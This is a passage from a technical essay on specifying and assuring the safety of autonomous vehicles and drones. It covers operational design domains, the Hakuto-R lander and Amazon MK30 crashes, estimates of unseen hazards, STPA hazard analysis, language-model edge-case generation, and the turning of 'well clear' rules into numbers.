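| Light | Daylight, or streets with working lamps | Camera |
| Connection | The remote centre answers a test message within one second | Continuous test messages |
| Other road users | Ordinary traffic, cyclists and pedestrians; no streets closed for events | Detector, city's list of closures |
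| The van | Load up to 800 kg, all sensors working | Self-test |

The lower speed limit on slippery roads is based on the stopping distance. At 12 metres per second, or 43 km/h, the van covers 6 metres before the brakes take effect and another 144/6 = 24 metres while slowing at 3 m/s². The total is 30 metres, the same as on a dry road at full speed, so the rule about braking for a person within 35 metres still works.

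ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from two others. The target operational domain is the real conditions in which people expect the vehicle to work, which for the van means the whole city, including its snow. The current operational domain is the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The van leaves its ODD when current conditions no longer match the table, and it needs a way to detect this.

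ISO 34503 does not cover the requirements for monitoring, so the van's engineers have to write them. The van can easily read a thermometer or look up its position, but it cannot measure grip directly until the tyres are close to slipping. An estimate based on rain and temperature is only a substitute for grip, just as the load on the landing gear was a substitute for "landed" at Warsaw. A warm, dry street with a patch of spilled oil would pass every check in the table.

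The van also has to detect in time that it has left its operating domain. Suppose it enters fog that cuts visibility to 25 metres, and its software needs three seconds of images to confirm this. At 54 km/h the van travels 45 metres in those three seconds, during which it could not stop within the visible distance. The engineers can allow for this by having the van slow down at the first signs of fog, well before visibility falls to the 60-metre limit. They also need separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering the domain. With a single threshold, a van would leave and re-enter the domain every few minutes when rainfall hovered around 5 millimetres an hour.

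### Why the list stays incomplete

ISO concedes that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that occurs where a vehicle operates. One reason is the number of combinations. If a domain has 20 attributes and each can take four values, it contains 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², cases. A simulator that ran one case per second would need about 35,000 years to run them all. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) lists the exponential growth in combinations among the reasons why engineers cannot predict the conditions that future autonomous systems will meet.

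The number of combinations makes testing look harder than it is, since most combinations are no more dangerous than their parts. Testers can cover every pair of values in a few dozen well-chosen runs, because there are only 3,040 pairs and each run covers 190 of them. These runs would expose a detector that fails on wet streets at dusk, but they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when three or four ordinary conditions coincide.

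In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a vehicle should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding up the pole, the vehicle must stay put until the worker turns the sign round. Any reasonable set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but the correct response depends on how they are connected, and the van's table has no row for that.

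Some attributes have no row because nobody has yet realised that they matter. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. Before that, few engineers would have thought to list the colour of pedestrians' coats as an operating condition. A learned detector may also depend on features that have no everyday name. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case can be a driving situation or a change in one patch of an image. Harel and colleagues add that engineers can imagine many conditions that current specification languages cannot describe, such as cyclists weaving unpredictably between road, pavement and crossing.

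Other conditions are easy to name, but the van cannot sense whether they hold. It cannot see a child behind a parked car or detect that an oncoming driver is drunk. Adding "no drunk drivers nearby" to the table would make the safety argument look stronger without making the van any safer.

Finally, the city changes. Koopman's examples of local knowledge include Halloween, foot races, and the chaos outside schools on the first day of term. A table that described the streets accurately in August can be wrong in September, even if nobody has altered the van or its software.

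These gaps are not new, but the driver used to handle them. As *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) explains, up to Level 2 the driver is responsible for handling the vehicle even outside its operational design domain and in scenarios that its developers never considered. In a driverless van, the software has to handle whatever the definition omits, even though nobody designed it for those conditions.

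### The lander over Atlas crater

Engineers can also know about a condition but fail to connect it with the assumption that depends on it. The Tokyo company ispace tried to land its first Hakuto-R lander in the Moon's Atlas crater on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, and published its findings a month later (ispace, 2023).

The lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km. Its computer estimated the altitude using an inertial measurement unit, which tracks motion by measuring accelerations, and compared the estimate with readings from a laser rangefinder. At first the two agreed. Then the lander crossed the crater's rim, a cliff about 3 km high, where the ground dropped away and the rangefinder correctly showed a sudden rise in altitude.

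The software filtered out any reading too far from its estimate, so it treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. An inertial estimate drifts when nothing corrects it, which may be why the final error was larger than the cliff's height. At the scheduled landing time, the computer estimated the altitude as zero, but the lander was still about 5 km above the surface, upright and sinking at less than 1 metre per second.

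At that speed it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the surface, but the fuel ran out first. A fall from 5 km in lunar gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 127 metres per second. This agrees with the company's estimate of more than 100 metres per second at impact, reported by AP (2023).

Scientific American described the landing as an automated process. Nobody could intervene, and there was no pilot aboard who could have looked out of the window. The ground team received data until the crash from a lander that was working almost perfectly.

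ispace included the filter so that the control system could withstand a failed sensor, as its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, explained at a briefing covered by SpaceNews. The filter relied on the assumption that a jump of this size means a broken rangefinder and not a change in the ground. That was reasonable for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. But ispace moved the landing to Atlas after its critical design review, the main check of a finished design, which it completed in February 2021.

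Accounts differ on how late the change came. In its written findings, ispace states only that it came after the review, whereas Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company chose Atlas just a month before the launch in December 2022. AP reports Ujiie as saying that the simulations left out the new site's terrain, while ispace wrote only that they did not adequately incorporate the environment along the route. In either case, the company changed one entry in the lander's operating conditions without adequately rechecking an assumption that depended on it. The American firm Draper had developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame and traced the failure to the requirements it had set.

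The loss is strong evidence that a list of conditions is not enough by itself, but weak evidence that the world contains unforeseeable surprises, since Atlas crater was on the maps. The list would have been more useful if the entry for the landing site had named every assumption that relied on flat ground, so that anyone changing the site would have known what to recheck.

Deleting the filter would not have been safe either. For its second attempt, ispace modified the software and chose the approach to the site carefully, Ujiie told *Nature*, as quoted in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon*. That lander crashed in June 2025, this time because the rangefinder was at fault. According to ispace (2025), valid readings came late and the lander could not slow down enough. The specification for such a lander has to cover both a faulty sensor and terrain that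 makes a working sensor look faulty.

### The mathematics of surprise

Engineers can estimate how often a system will meet conditions they did not think to list. The method comes from *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), in which the statistician I. J. Good credits the basic formula to Alan Turing. Good wrote about animals, but the same reasoning works for a van's log of unusual encounters.

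Suppose the log contains N encounters, and analysts have sorted them into kinds, such as "mattress in the road" or "cyclist towing a ladder". Pick any encounter and imagine that it came last. It would have been the first of its kind only if no other encounter in the log belongs to that kind. The share of encounters for which this is true is n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. So a natural estimate is

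P(the next encounter is of a new kind) ≈ n₁/N.

If the log holds 10,000 encounters and 400 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 4%. A van that has one unusual encounter per hour would meet a new kind about every 25 hours.

Software testers already use this idea. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to find faults. In a trial on six programs, totalling 8.2 months of running time, the estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer chose its inputs partly based on earlier results.

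Kinds of encounter are harder to define for the van than for a fuzzer. A fuzzer can define a kind precisely, for example as one path through the program's code, but analysts have to decide whether a cyclist towing a ladder differs from a cyclist towing a plank. The estimate approaches 100% if they sort so finely that almost every kind appears once, and zero if they lump everything together. The formula also assumes that the next encounter comes from the same conditions as the log, so engineers can learn little about November from a summer's driving. The estimate becomes less reliable as n₁ gets small, and new kinds may remain even if the log has no single sightings. It also counts harmless and deadly novelties equally.

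*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) gives a related method for calculating how many scenarios engineers must record to include, with a given level of confidence, every category more frequent than a chosen threshold. The rule of three applies again for a single category, so engineers need about three million scenarios to be 95% sure of recording a category that makes up one scenario in a million. But the method does not limit the combined risk from categories below the threshold, and those categories can account for most of the risk.

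Suppose two fleets of vans each have one dangerous surprise per 1,000 hours of driving. The surprises come in ten kinds in one fleet and 100,000 equally rare kinds in the other. Both developers test for 100,000 hours and repair each fault perfectly the first time it appears. If a kind occurs at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it stays hidden for t hours is e^(−λt), which is also the expected share of the original risk that remains.

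| | Fleet with 10 kinds | Fleet with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind appears once in | 10,000 hours | 100 million hours |
| Chance that a given kind stays hidden | e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005% | e^(−0.001), or about 99.9% |
| Share of risk removed | More than 99.99% | About 0.1% |
| Expected rate of surprises after testing | One in 22 million hours | One in 1,001 hours |

In the ten-kind fleet, there is a 99.95% chance that testing has found every fault. The other developer has made about a hundred repairs, ten times as many, but has barely reduced its fleet's risk. If one dangerous surprise in a thousand kills somebody, the other developer's fleet still causes one death per million hours, ten times the EU's indicative rate. Halving that risk would require 69 million hours of driving, which would take 1,500 vans more than ten years. During that driving, the vans would meet about 50,000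 dangerous surprises.

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) makes the same comparison in miles, using two vehicles that each have an unsafe surprise every million miles. One has 100 kinds of surprise and the other has 100,000. After a billion miles of testing, the first vehicle has met each kind about ten times. The second has met only 1% of its kinds, and has improved to one surprise every 1.01 million miles. Statisticians call a distribution like the second vehicle's heavy-tailed, meaning that very rare events together make up a large share of the total.

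A developer can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell which situation applies. In 100,000 hours, each fleet would meet about 100 dangerous surprises if nobody repaired anything. With ten kinds, each would appear about ten times, so n₁, the number of kinds seen exactly once, would almost certainly be zero. With 100,000 kinds, nearly all 100 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the next would almost certainly be new. After repairing a fault, the developer has to keep counting the situations that would have triggered it. Otherwise no kind would appear twice in the log, and even the ten-kind fleet would seem likely to keep meeting new kinds.

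It is uncertain whether real streets have so heavy a tail. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* calls the distribution long-tailed and "potentially even heavy-tailed", and Koopman's 2018 slide put a question mark after the phrase. In a more recent essay, Koopman argues more confidently that companies, after spending tens of billions of dollars, have realised there are too many rare cases to catch them all. This is an experienced observer's judgement, not a measured distribution. Some surprises are also more common than others, and testing finds those first. A new fleet may therefore improve quickly for a year and then slow down, so its early progress is a poor guide to how far it will get.

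The comparison also understates the value of repairs, because it assumes each one removes only one kind of surprise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 1,000 families of 100, and a good repair fixes a whole family. Each family appears once in a million hours, so 100,000 hours of testing removes about 9.5% of the risk instead of 0.1%. A rule such as "brake for any solid object of this size" can fix a whole family because it covers mattresses, ladders and fallen branches without naming them. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) also recommends inferring whole classes of unusual situations from those seen on the road. It adds that vehicles will need a way to detect surprises as they happen.

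If the tail is heavy, the safety case is harder to make. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might be economically infeasible, even when all the evidence about known hazards suggests the vehicle is safe enough. The van's developer could then have solved many problems and still have a large assurance gap.

### What a narrower domain buys

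Engineers can reduce the number of combinations by letting the van work in fewer conditions. If they allow only one value for each of six of the 20 attributes, such as daylight for lighting and dry for road surface, the number falls from 1.1 trillion to 268 million. The same test hours also give more evidence about the permitted conditions, because the vans spend all of them there.

Systems that operate in very narrow domains have a good safety record. Koopman and Wagner, in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, observe that older transport systems either left unexpected events to a human or controlled the surroundings. Lifts and automated light railways isolate their tracks from everyone else, and platform doors keep passengers off the line. The railway's designers don't need to predict how pedestrians behave between stations, because the isolated track keeps pedestrians out.

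A delivery van has to share the street, so its engineers can only choose which streets and hours to accept. How much safety they gain depends on whether dangerous surprises are more frequent in the conditions they exclude. Suppose 20% of the driving takes place at night and produces 60% of the dangerous surprises. If the vans stop working at night, 40% of the surprises remain for 80% of the hours, and the rate per hour halves. But if the surprises are spread evenly over day and night, the ban reduces them only by reducing driving, and the rate stays the same. Narrowing the domain works best against dangers that the engineers can already connect with a named condition, but they can't do this for much of a heavy tail.

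A low speed limit helps the van avoid some objects that the engineers didn't predict, such as a mattress. At 5 metres per second the van stops in five metres, so it can avoid many objects that it recognises late. However, driving takes three times as long as at full speed, and the van still has to see that something is there.

Restrictions can reduce a system's usefulness more than they first appear to. If the van may use 95% of the city's streets and a typical delivery needs 20 of them, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of direct routes stay inside the domain, assuming the forbidden streets are scattered at random. Detours make some of the other deliveries possible, but the van still can't reach an address on a forbidden street. Weather limits stop every van in the city at once. A company that promises daily deliveries would need spare vans and drivers for wet days, which would remove much of the reason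 for buying driverless ones.

Companies therefore face steady commercial pressure to widen the domain again. When ispace moved its landing site from a plain to a crater, it said it wanted to maximise the mission's benefit to the company and its customers. A delivery company will have similar reasons to add a street or raise the rain limit, and each change can undermine assumptions elsewhere in the specification.

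### When conditions change around the van

Even if its domain is narrow, the van can end up outside it, for example when it sets out in sunshine and is caught in a cloudburst. In older systems, a human operator often had the job of keeping within the limits, as a pilot does by avoiding bad weather. Koopman and Widen argue that a definition of safety for an autonomous vehicle must therefore require the vehicle to refuse journeys that would take it outside its domain, and to respond acceptably safely when an unforeseen event forces it out at short notice. On this view, a safety case that covers only the permitted conditions is incomplete.

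For example, Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* recounts how hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled and snarled traffic across San Francisco during a large power cut in December 2025. Conditions had changed around all the cars at the same time, although none of them had strayed. Koopman and Widen describe an earlier case in which another company's robotaxis stopped after a concert on another street reportedly overloaded the mobile network. The delivery van's table requires a working connection, so a similar event would put the whole fleet outside its domain within seconds.

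ISO 34503 calls for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle leaves its ODD, usually ending in some kind of stop. Koopman and Widen consider it even harder to recognise that the vehicle has left its ODD than to stop it safely. A simple comparison is enough for a condition that is in the table and that the van can sense, but for an unlisted condition the van needs some other sign that things are not normal. Learned components are a poor source of such signs because, as Koopman notes, they tend to be overconfident in the situations they were not trained for. This also limits remote assistance, since staff can help only if the van detects that it needs help and requests it.

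Disagreement between sensors is one possible sign that the system has left its stated operating conditions. If the van's laser scanner detects a solid object where the camera shows an empty road, either a sensor has failed or the van has met something new. Hakuto-R's software allowed only for a failed sensor. Unlike a lander with limited fuel, the van can slow down while it gathers more evidence.

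But a cautious monitor can give mostly false alarms when real surprises are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous surprises and gives a false alarm once every ten hours. A fleet of 100 vans, each driving twelve hours a day, would have about one genuine alarm a day and 120 false ones. If every alarm made a van stop in traffic, the stops could be more dangerous than the surprises. A less sensitive monitor would stop the vans less often but miss more of the dangerous surprises.

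## Finding the hazards that the specification must cover

The operational design domain lists the conditions in which the van works, but not what can go wrong there. Engineers look for that in a hazard analysis before they write most of the requirements. The hazards they find depend partly on whether they start from parts that fail, situations that a working design handles badly, or commands that are wrong for the moment.

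### Harm with and without a fault

Under ISO 26262, engineers start from malfunctions. They list what the van does, such as steering, braking and standing still, and ask what would happen if each function failed to act, acted unprompted, or acted too strongly or too weakly. Protective functions need the same analysis. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, note that an emergency shutdown is dangerous if it fails to act, but can also be dangerous if it acts in the wrong situation.

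This procedure is good at finding the effects of leaking brakes or a crashed computer, but it looks for departures from the intended behaviour. Adler and Klaes object that the specified behaviour may itself be unsafe in a situation nobody foresaw. They give the example of a mobile robot in an open work yard. If its engineers don't know about some type of moving object, the robot may swerve the wrong way even when every part is working. Similarly, an infrared camera that finds workers by their body heat works only if their clothes let enough heat through.

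ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm that arises when nothing has broken. Engineers look for a triggering condition, which is a set of circumstances that exposes a weakness in the design.

The van can cause a crash even when its scanner, brakes and software all do what their designers intended. Suppose steam rises from a manhole on a cold morning and the van's laser scanner detects it as a solid object. The van brakes fully from 54 km/h. A car is following 15 metres behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. When the car starts braking, the van is already travelling 27 km/h slower. That difference stays the same while both are braking, so the car hits the van at a relative speed of 27 km/h.

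*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that the standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Before anyone has thought of steam, the steaming manhole is an unknown and unsafe scenario. After the first collision or near miss, it is known but still unsafe. Engineers might then make the van check for a solid object with a second type of sensor before it brakes fully, as long as the check doesn't delay braking for a person. If tests confirm that this works, the scenario becomes known and safe.

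Engineers can test known unsafe scenarios one by one, but they have to search for unknown ones by driving and simulation, and they can't count how many remain. The fleet described earlier, with its heavy-tailed distribution of scenarios, would keep encountering new ones for years while the number of unknown unsafe scenarios hardly fell.

### STPA and the command to remain stopped

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of who controls what. In the van, software commands the motor and brakes, sensors report the results, and the remote centre can approve a plan. For each command, the analysts then ask when it would be harmful to give it, withhold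 it, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for reasons the software might do any of these things.

The "remain stopped" command keeps the brakes on after the van has halted, and it looks like the safest command the van has. Suppose customers collect their parcels from lockers in the van's side.

| The command is | Harmful case | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
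| Given | The van stands in a narrow street with an ambulance behind it | When an emergency vehicle needs to pass, the van must move to the nearest place that leaves 3.5 metres of road free |
| Not given | The van pulls away while a customer is reaching into a locker | The van must stay stopped while a locker is open or a person is within one metre, and must treat that person as present until it has detected them leaving |
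| Given too late | On a hill, the driving brakes release before the parking brake grips | The parking brake must hold the van before the driving brakes release |
| Held too long | A pedestrian has finished crossing but the van still waits, so drivers behind it pull into the oncoming lane | Within five seconds of the reason for a stop ending, the van must move off or ask the remote centre for help |

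On a 10% slope, the van rolls back nearly half a metre if neither brake holds it for one second, which is enough to trap somebody against a parked car. The last part of the locker requirement comes from asking why the van might pull away. A detector can miss a customer who kneels to pick up a parcel, so detecting nobody is poor evidence that the customer has gone.

An ISO 26262 analysis would probably find the rolling van, because a faulty brake could cause it. An ISO 21448 analysis should find the kneeling customer. Neither leads as directly to the ambulance, since the van has stopped as designed and touches nobody. But a team can use STPA in its ISO 21448 work, since Hodge and colleagues include system-level safety analysis among the ways to find triggering conditions.

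The requirements in the table can also conflict. If an ambulance arrives while a customer is standing beside the van, the van must move under one requirement and stay still under another. A courier would ask the customer to step back before driving on. The engineers have to write that sequence down, including what the van does if the customer doesn't move. STPA helps them notice the conflict, but they still have to decide which requirement takes priority.

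A filled-in table can still miss hazards, because whether a command is harmful depends on the circumstances. With twelve commands and four questions, a team has 48 boxes to fill, which is a few days' work. If five circumstances matter and each can take three values, there are 243 combinations per box and 11,664 in all. In practice, the analysts examine the combinations they think of. Hodge and colleagues note that STPA can produce many scenarios, of which only a small portion are edge cases, meaning rare situations at the boundaries of the operating domain.

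### Choosing which harms count

The ambulance appears in the table only because someone counted a delayed ambulance as a loss. A team that listed only collisions would have found nothing wrong with standing still. A driverless taxi could also go a year without a collision and still leave a passenger on a dark roadside, miles from home.

Public bodies also differ on which events to investigate. On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone clipped an internet cable after a delivery in Waco, Texas, and damaged its propellers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened an inquiry. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Accident records also omit the harms that residents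 of College Station, Texas, had complained about. They compared the drones' noise to chain saws and leaf blowers, and called the flights an invasion of their personal space.

The UN rules for automated vehicles include a requirement about "unreasonable disruption" of traffic, which needs explaining because almost any driving disrupts somebody. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises new wording that Britain proposed for the guidance in April 2026. The proposal would replace "prevent" with "allow" in a phrase about normal interaction with traffic, and soften "require" to "may technically require" where the guidance mentions what other people on the road have to do. The changes were meant to clarify that joining a motorway from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic do not violate the requirement, even though other people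 must adapt.

These examples settle cases that few people would have disputed, but not how long the van may wait behind a parked lorry while the remote centre considers its request. The guidance also has limited force because, as GlobalAutoRegs notes, it explains the regulation without adding obligations.

The van's engineers could write their own numerical limit, such as a maximum total delay. If the van blocks a lane for two minutes on a street that carries 600 vehicles an hour, it delays 20 vehicles by an average of one minute each, a total of 20 vehicle-minutes. At three in the morning, with six vehicles an hour, the same stop would probably delay nobody. This measure is easy to test, and it explains why the same stop can be reasonable at night and unreasonable at noon. But it would count a delayed ambulance the same as a delayed car, so the specification needs a separate rule for emergency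 vehicles, just as it needed a separate limit on harm to people outside the van.

The UN group has discussed who should carry out such a rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes one proposal that would make the driving system always responsible for detecting and responding to priority vehicles, and would delete examples that relied on remote intervention. A British proposal covers instructions from road-safety agents, such as "pull over" or "move out of the way". It would still allow manufacturers to use remote intervention or let the agent drive. Such remote intervention would not help the delivery van, because its remote staff cannot move it.

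### The MK30 crashes

A redesign can remove a safeguard if nobody has recorded everything the old part did. Two crashes at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024 may be an example. An MK30 delivery drone dropped its package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad, but at a height of 66 metres it switched off all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same from 56 metres.

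The NTSB gave the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight (record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*). The agency told the New York Post that the drones had wrongly detected a touchdown (reported in DroneDJ, 2025). The wrong altitude came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

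Accounts differ on what caused the lidar's false readings. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report based partly on NTSB documents, describes light rain and an update that made the sensors more susceptible to it. But according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. It is clear that a false altitude reading led to the propellers stopping, but the trigger for that reading is uncertain.

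The previous model, the MK27, also had two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that the ground pushed in on landing. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Because any two of the three included at least one switch, this arrangement prevented the power from being cut before a switch had detected the ground, without a separate rule requiring it.

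The protection this gives depends on how often each sensor is wrong. Suppose each of the three falsely reports a landing once in 1,000 flights, independently of the others. A drone that relies on lidar alone then cuts its power in the air once in 1,000 flights, while one that uses the two-out-of-three rule does so about three times in a million. If a bad update makes the lidar report a landing on every flight, the lidar-only drone falls every time, while the drone with the two-out-of-three rule falls about once in 500 flights.

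The rule also avoids the problem at Warsaw, where the A320's logic would not release the thrust reversers until there was weight on both legs. An MK27 that touched down on one prong could still switch off, because the lidar and one switch would agree.

Engineers removed the switches when they designed the MK30. Claims Journal, again citing an unnamed source, gives one possible reason. The MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about four metres, so the switches may have seemed unnecessary. But the MK30 still had to land at its base, and its software still had to detect when it had landed.

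Amazon disputes this reading. Its spokesperson called it irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident, and said the company had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors. Amazon's internal requirements are not public and may already have included the rule about touching the ground, with other equipment meant to fulfil it. The crashes show that the updated software could act on a false altitude without contact with the ground. Amazon has since said it uses several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading cannot cause an accident, and in March 2025 the FAA approved changes, including to the altitude sensing.

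Any of the three procedures could have found this hazard. In a failure analysis, engineers would ask what happens if the lidar reports too low an altitude. In an ISO 21448 analysis, they would look for rain or dust that could cause false readings, and in STPA they would ask when the "cut the power" command is harmful. It is hard to remember to repeat the analysis when a part is removed or the software changes. Tests that simulate failures help only if they include the right failures. Amazon describes tests that stop a motor in flight and disable the main flight computer. Both check what happens when a part stops working, but at Pendleton the lidar kept supplying readings that were wrong.

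### Edge cases from language models

Engineers have begun to use language models to suggest hazards they might have missed. Hodge and colleagues built one such system, which runs on a laptop. One model writes a scenario, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. A simulator then tests a robot in the revised scenario. If the robot does badly, the system prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it prompts for something new.

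The robot had learned by trial and error to cross a circular room, avoid obstacles and visit numbered tiles in order. The researchers compared the generated layouts with two sets of random ones. Each method supplied 512 layouts, and the robot tried each layout 50 times. They measured how often it finished, ran out of time or visited a wrong tile, and counted its collisions and steps. The robot finished about 80% of its attempts on the random layouts. On the generated layouts, it finished less often, collided more and generally took longer paths. One layout, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, produced 144 collisions in 50 attempts.

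The study is good evidence that such a system can find situations the robot handles badly, but weaker evidence that the models understood what makes a layout difficult. They usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random layouts varied in size. A longer task has more chances to go wrong. For example, a robot that reaches each next tile with 99% probability finishes a ten-tile layout 90% of the time and a 20-tile layout 82% of the time. Random layouts that all had ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have shown how much the models' other choices added.

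The models' written descriptions also need careful reading, because the researchers use them to identify triggering conditions. According to its description, a revised version of the cluster layout has fewer obstacles near the start, to improve reliability and reduce crashes. Collisions fell from 144 to 89, but timeouts rose from 2 to 15 and the robot's overall score got worse.

The generated layouts covered less of the room than the random ones. Their obstacles tended to lie along eight directions and in patterns such as circles and blocking lines. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods, and acknowledge that their system has "no absolute coverage metric" because its purpose is to find unknown scenarios. Engineers find a hazard if the robot crashes in a generated layout, but even if it gets through a thousand layouts without crashing, they have learned little about the layouts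 that the models never produced.

The Good-Turing estimate can't fill this gap when the log comes from a language model, because it then gives the probability that the model's next situation will be new, not the probability that the van will meet a new one. If the model has begun to repeat itself, the estimate will be reassuringly low, even if the city's streets hold many situations the model has never produced.

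Hodge and colleagues suggest switching between models to increase variety. Engineers could also compare two models' lists to estimate how many hazards both missed, as biologists do when counting animals. If one model finds 40 hazards, another finds 50, and 25 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 / 25 = 80. The models have found 65 between them, so about 15 remain. But this assumes that each model is equally likely to find the hazards the other found and the hazards the other missed. Models trained on much of the same text will tend to find and miss the same hazards, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

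The European Commission proposed a broader approach to coverage for the UN guidance, in which assessors could consider the operating environment, the vehicle's behavioural competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, along with how these four depend on one another. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a footnote acknowledges that no single item can robustly document coverage. Using all four makes it harder to overlook a whole category, such as emergency vehicles. But assessors can only check coverage against categories already defined, and a hazard such as a steaming manhole may not fit any of them.

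## Turning traffic, air and sea rules into testable conditions

Engineers can take some of the requirements that a hazard analysis calls for from existing traffic, air and sea rules. Drivers, pilots and ships' officers already follow these rules, which prevent many of the same accidents, and a machine that takes over their work has to follow them too. Some of the rules contain a number that software can check, such as a speed limit, but others depend on the judgement of whoever obeys them. Sogokon and colleagues point out that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout Britain's Highway Code would leave the text as imprecise as before.

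### Seamanship and "well clear"

The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea contain both kinds of rule. A ship counts as overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line pointing straight out from its side. A computer can work that out from two positions and a heading. But the crew must also take avoiding action "in ample time", and change course by enough for the other crew to notice readily. How much time is ample depends on the ship, since a loaded tanker might need far more than the two minutes that might be enough for a small ferry.

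Rule 2 is even harder to program. A crew that has followed every other rule can be at fault if it neglected a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by special circumstances. The same rule lets a crew depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. An officer learns ordinary practice from years at sea, and a court may decide afterwards whether the officer followed it. Like the "careful and competent" standard for drivers, the rule describes a kind of person, and an uncrewed ship has no such person aboard.

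American pilots must similarly watch for other aircraft, and a pilot who gives way must pass "well clear". *An Exploratory Evaluation of UAS Detect and Avoid Operations*, by Rorie, Monk and colleagues, describes pilots complying by looking out of the window and applying "a subjective judgment of safe separation". Engineers have since had to turn this judgement into numbers more than once.

### Three numbers for large drones

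An uncrewed aircraft needs a detect-and-avoid system in place of the pilot's eyes. Weibel and Edwards (2011) explained how the vague phrase "well clear" held back work on these systems. Engineers had good methods for measuring how well a system prevents an imminent collision, but not how well it stays well clear, because nobody had defined the term analytically. The paper proposed a boundary at the point where the risk of collision first becomes unacceptable. Somebody still has to decide what risk is unacceptable, but can do so once in advance instead of leaving each pilot to judge it in flight.

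In 2015 an American research panel chose values for large uncrewed aircraft, as Serres (2019), in *Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid*, recounts. Two aircraft are no longer well clear of each other when all of these conditions hold:

- the time to closest approach, calculated in a modified way, is 35 seconds or less;
- on their present courses they will pass within 4,000 feet (about 1,200 metres) of each other horizontally;
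- their heights differ by 450 feet (137 metres) or less.

The modification to the time deals with aircraft that converge slowly. Two aircraft flying almost side by side, 200 metres apart and closing at 1 metre per second, are 200 seconds from a collision, so a plain limit of 35 seconds would treat them as safe. Engineers therefore use

τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c),

where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is the speed at which they are closing and D is 4,000 feet. Once r is no greater than D, τ counts as zero, so the slow pair fails the test. For a pair closing at 100 metres per second, τ falls to 35 seconds when they are about 3.9 km apart.

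The panel tested its values against the risk of a near mid-air collision, which it defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It wanted fewer than 5% of boundary violations to lead to one, and the chosen values achieved 2.2%. The panel also wanted the drone to stay far enough from airliners that it would rarely set off TCAS, the collision alarm they carry. According to Serres, those alarms were a major influence on the result. The definition of "well clear" therefore depends partly on how TCAS is set.

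To keep 4,000 feet from an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position, a drone needs a radar weighing more than 50 pounds (23 kg), which many medium-sized drones cannot carry. But an aircraft without a transponder has no TCAS for the drone to set off. Serres and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory therefore simulated a million realistic encounters with such aircraft and compared four smaller definitions with the original. Each had the same vertical limit of 450 feet.

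| Definition | Horizontal distance | Time limit | Near collisions that remain when the drone uses its avoidance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 values | 4,000 ft | 35 s | 2.8% |
| Candidate 1 | 2,000 ft | 15 s | 2.1% |
| Candidate 2 | 2,200 ft | None | 2.1% |
| Candidate 3 | 1,500 ft | 15 s | 2.8% |
| Candidate 4 | 2,500 ft | 25 s | 1.6% |

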